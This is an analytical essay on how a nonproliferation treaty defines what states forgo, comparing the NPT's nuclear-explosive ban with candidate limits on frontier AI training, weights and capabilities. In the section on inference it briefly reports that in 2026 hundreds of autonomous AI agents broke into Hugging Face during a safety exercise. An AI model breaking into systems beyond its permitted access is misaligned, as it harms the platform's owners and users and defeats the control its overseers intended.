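# Defining what a state gives up in a nonproliferation bargain: nuclear explosive devices and frontier AI

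## What a nonproliferation bargain asks a state to give up

A nonproliferation agreement is a treaty under which states that lack a dangerous technology promise not to acquire it, usually in exchange for something they want. The best known is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, entered into force on 5 March 1970 and now has about 190 parties. Researchers have since proposed international agreements to limit frontier AI, meaning artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their time, and the NPT is an obvious precedent to study.

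Every nonproliferation agreement has to name its forgone object, which is the thing or act that a party promises not to have or do. In the NPT it is "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". AI has no settled equivalent, and the candidate phrases would prohibit quite different conduct.

### The exchange in the NPT

The NPT has two classes of member. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

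Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear explosive devices to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive such devices, not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek help in making them. Article III requires these states to accept safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs to verify that states do not divert nuclear energy from peaceful uses to explosives.

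Articles IV and VI set out what non-nuclear-weapon states get in return. Article IV recognises every party's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and encourages cooperation in it. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race. States have argued ever since about what this commits them to. On a narrow reading, it requires only honest negotiation, but many non-nuclear-weapon states read it as a duty to disarm. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the parties must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but it set no deadline.

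The same few words fix what the five may not hand over, what the others may not make and what the inspectors guard against. By subtraction they also fix what Article IV leaves open. A drafter who widens or narrows the forgone object therefore changes the whole exchange, including the price. (The NPT leaves the words themselves undefined.)

During the negotiations, some predicted that 25 to 30 states would have nuclear weapons within twenty years. Only four states beyond the original five have them or probably have them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a device in 2006. It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves for limiting the spread, since an ally's promise of nuclear protection also gave many states a reason not to acquire their own weapons.

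An AI agreement need not copy the NPT's division of states into two classes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO members and China sign and that some states with much less ability to develop frontier AI stay out. This is nearly the reverse of the NPT, since the leading states would restrict themselves while weaker states remained outside. The definition would also require signatories to give up more, because they would be stopping work already under way.

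### How developers make and use a frontier model

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which determine the model's output for a given input. A developer starts with more or less arbitrary values and runs a program that feeds the model text or other data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. A training run is a computation that sets or changes the parameters. A frontier training run repeats these steps over trillions of words and word fragments.

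Frontier AI models are trained on many thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps it takes. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a chip can perform 10¹⁵ steps a second (a one followed by fifteen zeros) but achieves 40% of that rate in practice. Ten thousand such chips running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is the same for 1,000 chips running for 1,000 days or 40,000 chips running for 25 days. A draft that limits the number of chips therefore restricts something different from a draft that limits FLOP, though people often talk as if one limit implied the other.

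Training an AI model produces a file, the model weights. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, about what a portable drive holds. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Unlike plutonium, the file can be copied, so a thief can steal it and leave the original in place. A model whose weights are published for anyone to download is usually called an open-weight model, and some developers release theirs this way.

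Developers usually continue training a model after the first large run. In this post-training, they might train it on examples of good answers or reward it for solving mathematical and programming problems. Post-training can make a model considerably more capable, and anyone who has the weights can do it, not only the original developer.

Inference is running a trained model to get outputs without changing its parameters. The same chips can often be used for both training and inference, which complicates inspection. Harm also tends to appear during inference, because an operator can run many copies of one set of weights at once. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise. An agent here is a model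 in a program that lets it take actions, such as running code, over many steps.

### Three places to draw the line

A drafter could put the prohibition at several points in this chain. The earliest is the training run, where the bargain would prohibit any run above a stated number of FLOP. Finke assumes a ceiling of this type, following a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues. He writes that even a ceiling below current practice would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models that developers can train beneath it.

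Alternatively, a state could promise not to possess the weights of any model in some capability class, such as every model at least as strong overall as a named reference model, however it obtained them. This would cover a state that downloads, buys or steals a model it did not train. Article II of the NPT covers both "manufacture" and "otherwise acquire", while a ceiling on training runs covers only the equivalent of manufacture.

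The treaty could instead define what is banned by capability. It might forbid any model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, regardless of its size or where its weights came from. Whether a model was forbidden would then depend on a test result, and someone would have to write the test, run it and settle disputes over the score.

A state that downloads a powerful open-weight model does not break a ceiling on training, but it may violate a possession rule as soon as the download finishes. If another state uses an unusually good method to train a small model that turns out to be expert at breaking into computer networks but can do little else, only the capability rule is certain to prohibit that model. A third state could violate the training ceiling without endangering anyone if it uses an enormous amount of compute to train a model that only forecasts the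 weather.

Calls for limits often fail to distinguish between these objects. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, who urged Congress in November 2026 to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". The pause concerns an activity, while the ban concerns a level of ability, since superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Each would need a separate legal clause and different evidence of a breach.

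### Five tests, and how a bomb fares

Five questions help to judge any proposed forgone object.

1. Can a state know in advance whether the treaty forbids an act? A ministry should be able to tell a laboratory yes or no before work begins. If the answer depends on how the project turns out, honest states will break the rule by accident and dishonest ones will claim that they did.
2. Can an outsider check? A rule may be perfectly clear to the state that obeys it and still leave no trace that a rival or an inspector could find.
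3. Does the line track the danger? It can miss in both directions, by letting something dangerous through or by catching something harmless.
4. What lawful benefit does the state lose?
5. Does the line survive technical change, or will the same words mean something much weaker in five years?

These conflict with each other. Finke describes the conflict in a related problem, deciding the conditions under which parties should relax a limit on AI. He wants a condition to be verifiable and to capture the real level of risk accurately, but he finds that the two goals generally trade off, because progress in research or in a society's resilience is hard to establish unambiguously. He also separates two questions that the word "verifiable" tends to blur, whether a condition is clearly defined and whether the parties have evidence they all trust. The first and second tests above differ in the same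 way.

He ranks accuracy first, the preservation of national sovereignty second and verifiability third, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Verifiability arguably deserves a higher rank for a prohibition, which binds parties every day, than for a relaxation condition, which they consult only occasionally, perhaps at a conference. Each party's willingness to obey a prohibition depends on whether it can see the others obeying. He also warns that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the wording of a condition whatever its purpose, and this applies to a prohibition with little change. Under a training ceiling, companies would presumably build the best model that fits just beneath it.

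A complete nuclear bomb does well on most of the tests. A government that assembles one knows it is doing so. A state that gives up bombs loses almost no civil benefits, since power reactors and medical isotopes do not need them, although engineers once proposed using nuclear blasts to dig canals. The description also still works, covering both a 1945 fission bomb and a modern thermonuclear warhead despite their very different designs.

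It is hard to check directly whether a state has built a weapon, because a finished one is small enough to hide in an ordinary building. Seismometers can detect a test explosion from far away, but by then prevention has already failed. Inspectors under Article III therefore mostly watch nuclear material, which they can measure, as a stand-in for the weapons themselves.

Whether a state has a bomb is a somewhat less reliable measure of the danger than it first seems. A state can lawfully enrich uranium under safeguards until only the last steps before a bomb remain, a position some analysts call a "virtual" weapons programme. Mohamed ElBaradei, when he headed the IAEA, called the spread of enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel) the Achilles' heel of the nonproliferation regime.

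The fourth test is probably the most difficult one for frontier AI. A model that can attack a network can usually also help defend one, and it can write software and assist research, so a state that forgoes the model loses all of these uses. According to Finke, this loss of benefits is why most proposals to limit AI treat the limits as temporary. By contrast, the parties to the NPT were giving up nuclear explosive devices, which have almost no civil use, and they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

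### Where diplomacy stands

As of the start of December 2026, no treaty limits frontier AI. The closest thing to a negotiation is a series of talks between the United States and China, which has produced a plan for an emergency channel, some spoken understandings and agreements to keep talking.

The two governments agreed to launch a dialogue on AI when President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". That aim concerns third parties' possession of model weights and would not require either government to give anything up.

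Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected the US and China to try early in their AI talks to agree on "what defines a frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that a first session had just taken place. No agreed definition has appeared in public.

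At their Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue their dialogue on AI. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry also gave November for the next round, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Even an incident channel needs a definition of what must be reported. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough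 behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

It is unclear whether the dialogue formally met in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said beforehand that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions no session of the dialogue and no limit on any model or training run.

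The most specific result came the day after, when Bessent said both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. This restricts how a state uses AI, but not what it builds. VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major, how much human participation is enough, or how to monitor compliance. The understanding therefore does badly on the first two tests.

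Washington is also pursuing denial, a quite different method. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times. Such export controls slow a rival without requiring it to promise anything, and they offer it nothing corresponding to Article IV.

In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. But on 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises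 contre des risques « accrus »* (2026).

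## Naming the object: the undefined terms of the NPT

Article II of the NPT depends on three terms, "nuclear weapon", "nuclear explosive device" and "manufacture", and the treaty defines none of them. The first two have caused little trouble. A bomb is a physical object that a state either has or does not have, a clarity that drafters of an AI treaty might envy. Governments and lawyers still disagree about the meaning of "manufacture", which determines how close a state may lawfully come to having a bomb.

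### Why the NPT has no definition of a nuclear weapon

The United States originally planned to include a definition of "nuclear weapons" in the treaty. Most of the public negotiation took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. The American amendments of March 1966 left a blank after the words "nuclear weapons". The American delegation said it was convinced that the treaty needed a definition, which technical experts could write when the time came. Timerbaev, who served on the Soviet delegation, writes in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the two governments later decided to do without one.

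Mason Willrich, a former lawyer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested that the treaty omitted a definition for a political reason, since one might have drawn attention to how much the Soviet Union had conceded over American nuclear arrangements in NATO. Some allies operated aircraft and missiles built to carry American warheads, and a careful definition would have shown that the treaty did not prohibit them.

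Leaving the terms undefined did little harm, because the negotiators had the same objects in mind. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Senate that the treaty covered bombs and warheads but not their delivery vehicles, and the Soviet government raised no objection. The treaty covered warheads for defensive missiles and nuclear demolition charges, but not nuclear-powered submarines, since their reactors only propel them.

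William Foster, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, came closest to a definition in Geneva in June 1967, when he said that all nuclear weapons can release a huge amount of energy in a short time from a fairly small and light source. Timerbaev treats this statement as part of the treaty's negotiating record because nobody challenged it. The Americans also said that the treaty did not restrict controlled fusion, and nobody challenged that either.

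The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans nuclear weapons for all its parties, also does not define "nuclear weapon" or "nuclear explosive device". The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which assesses states' conduct against the treaty, nevertheless finds that states have a settled understanding of both terms. On that understanding, a nuclear explosive device is one whose explosive effects come mainly from nuclear chain reactions, and a nuclear weapon is such a device fitted into a missile, rocket or bomb.

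An undefined term could work in the NPT because every delegation in Geneva could point to the same examples, and a bomb was physically very different from the nearest lawful thing, a reactor. The term "frontier model" has neither advantage. Models differ by degree, and the strongest model one year may be ordinary the next.

### Why the treaty also bans "other nuclear explosive devices"

In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals, release natural gas and recover oil. The United States argued in Geneva in August 1966 that no state could learn to set off a peaceful nuclear explosion without also learning to set off a weapon. By December 1966, American and Soviet negotiators had privately agreed on a text that covered "other nuclear explosive devices", and the phrase became public in the identical drafts that the two governments presented in August 1967.

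The NPT's wording had a precedent in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. An American draft of 1962 would have allowed peaceful explosions subject to controls. The Soviet Union rejected the controls, so the final text banned any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in those places.

Brazil and India objected strongly to the ban. Brazil said it did not want nuclear weapons but would not waive its right to make nuclear explosives for large engineering works. It compared the ban to asking peaceful countries to give up ordinary industrial explosives. It also argued the ban would be ineffective, since a state could build a weapon without exploding one. India's delegate said Switzerland did not make cars but would hardly sign away the right to make them.

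These arguments about fairness and economics did not address the technical point. As Timerbaev recounts, no delegation could show any difference between the technology of a weapon and that of a peaceful explosive. Japan and Italy accepted the ban but wanted it to lapse if such a difference ever appeared. Foster similarly replied to Brazil that the ban would hold unless somebody invented a nuclear explosive that could not serve as a weapon.

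The NPT's drafters barred non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear explosive devices for any purpose. In return, Article V promised those states a share in any benefits of peaceful explosions. The promise required little of the nuclear-weapon states, because the engineering projects produced few benefits. A treaty that banned AI systems regardless of their purpose would have to offer much more compensation, because states would lose more.

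### The definition in the Treaty of Tlatelolco

Latin American governments did define "nuclear weapon" in the treaty they concluded in February 1967 to keep such weapons out of their region. Article 5 of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America (Tlatelolco Treaty)*, published by the IAEA, covers "any device which is capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" and that also has "a group of characteristics that are appropriate for use for warlike purposes". It excludes the missile or other carrier if this can be separated from the device.

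The final Tlatelolco definition depends only on what a device is and what it can do, not on anyone's intention. An inspector could in principle establish both by examining the device. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, on which the Latin American drafters seem to have drawn, instead refers to a device's "principal purpose". An earlier draft of the treaty also included whether someone intended the device for military use.

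However, Article 18 of the same treaty reopened the question. It allows peaceful explosions, "including explosions which involve devices similar to those used in nuclear weapons", if they comply with the rest of the treaty, particularly Articles 1 and 5. Brazil read this as permission to build such devices. Alfonso García Robles, the Mexican diplomat generally considered the treaty's architect, disagreed. He argued that a state would first have to prove that its explosion did not require a nuclear weapon as Article 5 defines one, which experts agreed was impossible with existing technology.

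The Soviet Union put off signing the protocol for nuclear-weapon states until 1978, partly because of the dispute over Article 18. When it ratified, it declared that any peaceful nuclear explosion by a party would violate the treaty. Tlatelolco defined nuclear weapons, which the NPT did not, but its exception for peaceful explosions removed much of the certainty that the definition had provided. The NPT had no such exception, so it was clearer about peaceful explosions.

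### India's explosion and the word "peaceful"

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground and called the explosion peaceful. India had refused to join the NPT, so it did not violate the treaty. Its defence minister had told parliament two years earlier that Indian scientists were studying such explosions. The American analyst William Bader had already pointed out that a programme of this kind would bring India much of the prestige China had gained from its weapons, without the stigma of becoming a nuclear-weapon country.

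The word "peaceful" did matter in India's agreement with Canada. India made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and it maintained that it had kept its promise because the explosion was peaceful. Canada disagreed, but the agreement's wording did not settle the matter. Article II of the NPT would have settled it, because it bars a party from making any nuclear explosive device, whatever the device is called.

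Governments that export nuclear equipment drew the same conclusion. Under the guidelines that fifteen of them adopted in London in 1977, as Timerbaev describes them, an assurance of peaceful use was no longer enough. A supplier could transfer listed items only after the buyer's government gave a formal assurance excluding any use that would lead to a nuclear explosive device.

Article IV of the NPT does not define "peaceful". Jonas and Braunstein (2018), in *What's Intent Got to Do With It*, point to two military uses of nuclear material that are not explosive: naval reactor fuel, and depleted uranium in tank armour and armour-piercing shells. Article II does not ban either, since neither is a nuclear explosive device, but it is doubtful whether Article IV protects them. They argue that these uses should not count as peaceful, although the United States has long taken "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive"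 rather than "non-military". A treaty that prohibits an object and separately protects a class of purposes will probably leave some uses neither prohibited nor protected.

### How early does manufacture begin?

A state that assembles a complete bomb has clearly manufactured one. It is much harder to say how far back the manufacture goes.

The first American draft, in August 1965, prohibited manufacture. The Soviet draft of the following month also prohibited preparing for it. The American amendments of March 1966 mentioned preparation only in the clauses on assistance, so a state could still have prepared on its own. The final treaty does not mention preparation.

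Alva Myrdal represented Sweden in Geneva, and her country had itself done research on atomic weapons in the 1950s and early 1960s. In February 1966 she compared manufacture to a ladder with many rungs and asked which one the treaty should block. She wanted one somewhere in the middle. A ban on only the final act, she argued, would come too late in a long chain of decisions, while a ban that reached politicians' first thoughts and scientists' laboratory work would be hard to enforce and too intrusive.

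One is hard to find because much of the early work is ambiguous. As Timerbaev reports her argument, a government might plan research, obtain fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction) and perhaps even build an enrichment plant before making any political decision in favour of weapons. Only later steps, such as organising a test, would give convincing evidence.

The same problem would arise for a ban on training runs above some number of FLOP. Before a large run begins, a developer buys chips, collects data and trains smaller models to test its methods. The treaty would have to specify whether any of this already counts as part of the prohibited act.

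Other governments instead listed what "manufacture" did not include. In November 1967 Switzerland submitted a note stating that the word did not cover uranium mining, enrichment, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, or the production of fuel elements and heavy water, as long as these activities were for civil purposes. Neither co-chairman disagreed, according to Timerbaev. The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* notes that the United States told other governments during the negotiations that they could enrich uranium and stockpile it under IAEA safeguards.

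### The Foster criteria

When the Senate considered the treaty in 1968, the US government did not think it could fully define "manufacture." Foster instead gave the Foreign Relations Committee general observations, which are still the fullest official account of the term.

Foster put purpose first, saying that facts showing that an activity was aimed at acquiring a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". He gave two examples of manufacture, which were building an experimental or prototype device and producing any component that could be relevant only to a nuclear explosive device.

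He then listed activities that would not in themselves be violations. A state could enrich uranium and stockpile fissile material for a peaceful programme if it did so under safeguards. It could also develop fast breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume, and plutonium-fuelled power reactors, which might involve research on plutonium metal. In his view, safeguards helped to remove suspicion about an activity but did not prove that it was lawful.

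These criteria combine two tests. The test for components concerns the object itself, so an engineer can apply it by asking whether a part has any other use. Applying the test of purpose requires evidence about the state, which may lie in budgets, secret orders or the organisation that runs the work. An enrichment plant could therefore be lawful in one state while an identical plant is unlawful in another.

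The table compares five acts under a reading of Article II that covers only the finished device, under Foster's criteria, and under the TPNW, which adds the word "develop". The last column follows the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's interpretation.

| Act | Finished-device reading of the NPT | Foster's criteria | TPNW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on nuclear materials | Allowed | Allowed in a safeguarded peaceful programme | Banned if it is meant to prepare for a weapon |
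| Uranium enrichment | Allowed by Article II | Allowed in a safeguarded peaceful programme | Banned if it is meant for weapons |
| Weapon design, on paper or by computer | Allowed | Not mentioned; the purpose counts against the state | Banned |
| Making and testing components | Allowed until the state assembles them | A breach if a component has no other use; otherwise the purpose matters | Banned for key components of a weapon; dual-use parts depend on intention |
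| Assembly of a device, including a prototype | A breach | A breach | Banned |

All three agree only on the last row. Weapon design is the hardest case under Foster's criteria. Nobody designs a nuclear warhead for a civil purpose, so the intention is clear, but it is hard to call a drawing or a computer simulation manufacture.

### Iran's weapons work

Iran is the best test of these readings, because it has been a party to the NPT since 1970 and is known to have worked on the middle rungs. The IAEA published its final assessment of the long-standing suspicions in December 2015. It concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device, and that some of this work continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills. The agency found no credible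 sign that the work continued after 2009 or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it.

The assessment covered computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device, which is weapon design, and a type of fast, precise detonator. The IAEA judged that Iran's detonators had features relevant to a nuclear device, but acknowledged that such detonators had a growing number of civil and conventional military uses. They therefore don't fit Foster's example of a component with no other use, and judging them requires looking at the purpose of the whole programme.

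If Article II bans only the finished device, none of this work by Iran violated it. Under Foster's criteria, a coordinated programme is strong evidence of a prohibited purpose, but someone would still have to decide whether studies and modelling can amount to manufacture. The US State Department took the broader view in 2005, concluding that Iran was pursuing an effort to manufacture nuclear weapons in violation of Article II.

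The international response mostly avoided that question. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2021), the IAEA's Board of Governors found in September 2005 that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement, and reported the case to the UN Security Council the following February. The Council then used its powers over threats to international peace to order Iran to suspend enrichment, while acknowledging Iran's Article IV rights. In December 2015, after the IAEA's assessment, the board closed its consideration of the outstanding issues.

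A rule about nuclear material is easier to apply than one about computer models of an explosion, because a model need not leave any particles behind. Inspectors detected uranium particles at undeclared locations in Iran, and the State Department wrote in 2020 that intentionally failing to declare such material would clearly violate the safeguards agreement and Article III.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), addressed the gap by listing prohibited activities. Iran promised not to design or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. It also promised not to develop or acquire certain detonation systems, high-speed diagnostic cameras and explosively driven neutron sources. The detonation systems and cameras have other uses, so a joint commission could approve them for non-nuclear work under monitoring. This list answers Myrdal's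 question much more precisely than the NPT does. But the deal bound only one suspected state, and its drafters already knew roughly what that state had done.

American intelligence agencies also use a more detailed description than the one in Article II. Their annual threat assessment in 2024 said that Iran was not carrying out the "key nuclear weapons-development activities necessary to produce a testable nuclear device". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, later assessments in 2024 and 2025 omitted that phrase, and the 2026 annual assessment does not address Iran's weapons activities. By then, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities*, Israel had attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Israel and the United States had attacked them together in February 2026. It is therefore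 hard to tell from public evidence what stage of weapons development Iran is now at.

### The narrow and broad readings of Article II

On the narrow reading, a state violates the ban on manufacture only when it physically builds a device. Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, has defended a similar position in Iran's case. It fits his wider view of the treaty. According to a critical review of his book published by the Arms Control Association, he sees the NPT as a contract with three equal purposes: nonproliferation, peaceful use and disarmament. If peaceful use matters as much as nonproliferation, there is less reason to resolve every doubt about Article II against the state that wants the technology.

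The wording gives this reading some support. "Manufacture" ordinarily means making a thing, and the NPT's negotiators had the phrase "prepare for the manufacture" in front of them and did not use it. The TPNW's drafters later added "develop", which suggests that "manufacture" does not obviously include research and design, though they may only have wanted to remove any doubt.

The authority of Foster's criteria is also questionable, since he gave them to his own country's legislature. In May 1967 the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, denied that American interpretations of the treaty's effect on a future European federation could bind anyone else. The American delegation agreed that no government could bind all the others with its interpretation, and by that logic Foster's criteria do not bind Iran.

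Timerbaev gives the criteria more weight. He writes that they came out of private talks among the United States, the Soviet Union and America's allies, that specialists shared an understanding of them, and that nobody contested them. He considers the purpose of a nuclear activity central to the meaning of Article II. His testimony matters because he negotiated for the Soviet Union, opposite Foster, and had no obvious reason to promote an American interpretation.

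Some lawyers go further than Foster. Jonas and Braunstein quote Eldon Greenberg, a legal adviser to the Nuclear Control Institute, who proposed presuming that an activity is aimed at weapons, and therefore violates the treaty, if it has great proliferation risks, no reasonable civil justification and no certainty that safeguards would be effective. They also cite Robert Zarate, who argues that the right to peaceful energy excludes technology and assistance that could help a non-nuclear-weapon state make a nuclear explosive device, even if the technology is not itself explosive.

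Greenberg's presumption would make the rule easier to enforce, because inspectors would no longer need to prove a secret intention. But it would also shift the burden of proof to the accused state and make the law depend on judgements about what counts as a reasonable civil programme. States that wanted fuel-cycle technology did not knowingly accept such a presumption in 1968. Jonas and Braunstein themselves explain that the drafters left enrichment and reprocessing out of Article IV so that both sides could claim success.

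A worse problem with the purely narrow reading is that it would let a state make every part of a bomb and store the parts in adjoining rooms, as long as nobody assembled them. A factory that produces car engines is surely manufacturing, even if another factory assembles the cars. The case for Foster's view on dedicated components is therefore strong, even without his authority. The case that Article II prohibits design and calculation is weaker, and a drafter who wants to prohibit them should do so explicitly, as the TPNW and the JCPOA did.

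The device, by contrast, has been a bright line, a limit whose crossing all parties would recognise without argument. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a bomb. Neither government argued that a party could lawfully keep one.

The treaty draws no comparable line across the steps that lead to a device. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) describes a State Department analyst's warning that a state could lawfully reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty and then leave. Article X requires only three months' notice. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) traces the danger to the negotiators, who made withdrawal relatively easy and left largely undefined how the right to peaceful energy applied to producing explosive fuels.

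## Choosing a measurable stand-in: the IAEA significant quantity

Inspectors monitor nuclear material because they could hardly verify compliance with an undefined term like "manufacture". Every nuclear explosive needs plutonium or a suitable kind of uranium, and inspectors can weigh, sample and seal both.

The system dates from April 1971, when the IAEA's Board of Governors agreed on a model safeguards agreement for the non-nuclear-weapon states. Each state declares its nuclear material and reports every later change, and inspectors check the reports against what they find. CSSS/JMCNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2019) describes the agreement as a compromise between industrial states that wanted little interference with their nuclear power programmes and others that wanted early warning of diversion. Diversion means taking material out of civil use for a weapon or for unknown purposes.

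The model agreement calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", but it does not specify how much is significant or how soon is timely. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), a group of technical advisers proposed numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis.

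### The definition and the values

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The quantity allows for material that a state would unavoidably lose in processing. It differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

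For uranium, the IAEA counts only the uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium is "highly enriched" once uranium-235 makes up at least 20% of it. The significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 is therefore contained in about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment, or about 42 kg at 60%.

The table gives the main values from the glossary, together with the detection goals that Cochran lists.

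| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it into bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Either material inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
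| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The figure for low-enriched uranium is higher because a state would have to enrich it further before using it in a bomb. As a result, 375 kg of uranium counts as one significant quantity just below 20% enrichment but three at 20%, although the material is nearly the same. By Cochran's calculation, 375 kg of uranium at about 20% contains 75 kg of uranium-235, and further enrichment would turn it into roughly 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or three significant quantities.

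A significant quantity is the size of loss that IAEA inspectors must be able to notice. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that it is neither the minimum needed for a bomb nor the amount in one bomb, though journalists and even specialists often describe it as one or the other. It is also not a legal limit. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary states that the document has no legal status, and a state may lawfully own many significant quantities if it keeps them under safeguards.

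### How the two figures set the inspection calendar

Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a bomb. The IAEA estimates it pessimistically, assuming that the state has already built the necessary workshops, practised with substitute metals, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the device.

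A state could take a significant quantity all at once or in small amounts over an accounting period. Inspectors check for gradual theft by periodically comparing everything that entered and left a plant with what is still there. They visit more often to catch sudden theft, at intervals that depend on the material's conversion time. Separated plutonium could be in a bomb within weeks, so the goal is to detect its loss within a month. Low-enriched uranium needs much more work, so the goal is a year. The IAEA may accept longer intervals in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

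Cochran considers the one-month detection goal too long. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, made the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so he finds the IAEA's estimate of 7–10 days realistic and cannot see why the goal is three or four times as long. (Transport and assembly would narrow the gap a little.) He also considers a month too short, because diplomacy would need far longer to stop a state. Inspectors would first have to report to the IAEA's board, and the board to the UN Security Council. He adds that inspections were less frequent than the goals required, because the agency lacked money and member states resisted.

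### Iran's stock in significant quantities

According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began attacking its nuclear facilities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this. Iran had reached 60% in steps, and the calculation treats the whole stock as being at that level:

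440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

Iran also had 6,024.4 kg of uranium enriched up to 5%. That is almost fourteen times as much uranium, but it contained at most 301 kg of uranium-235, or about four significant quantities at 75 kg each. The total mass of Iran's "enriched uranium stockpile" therefore combines very different materials.

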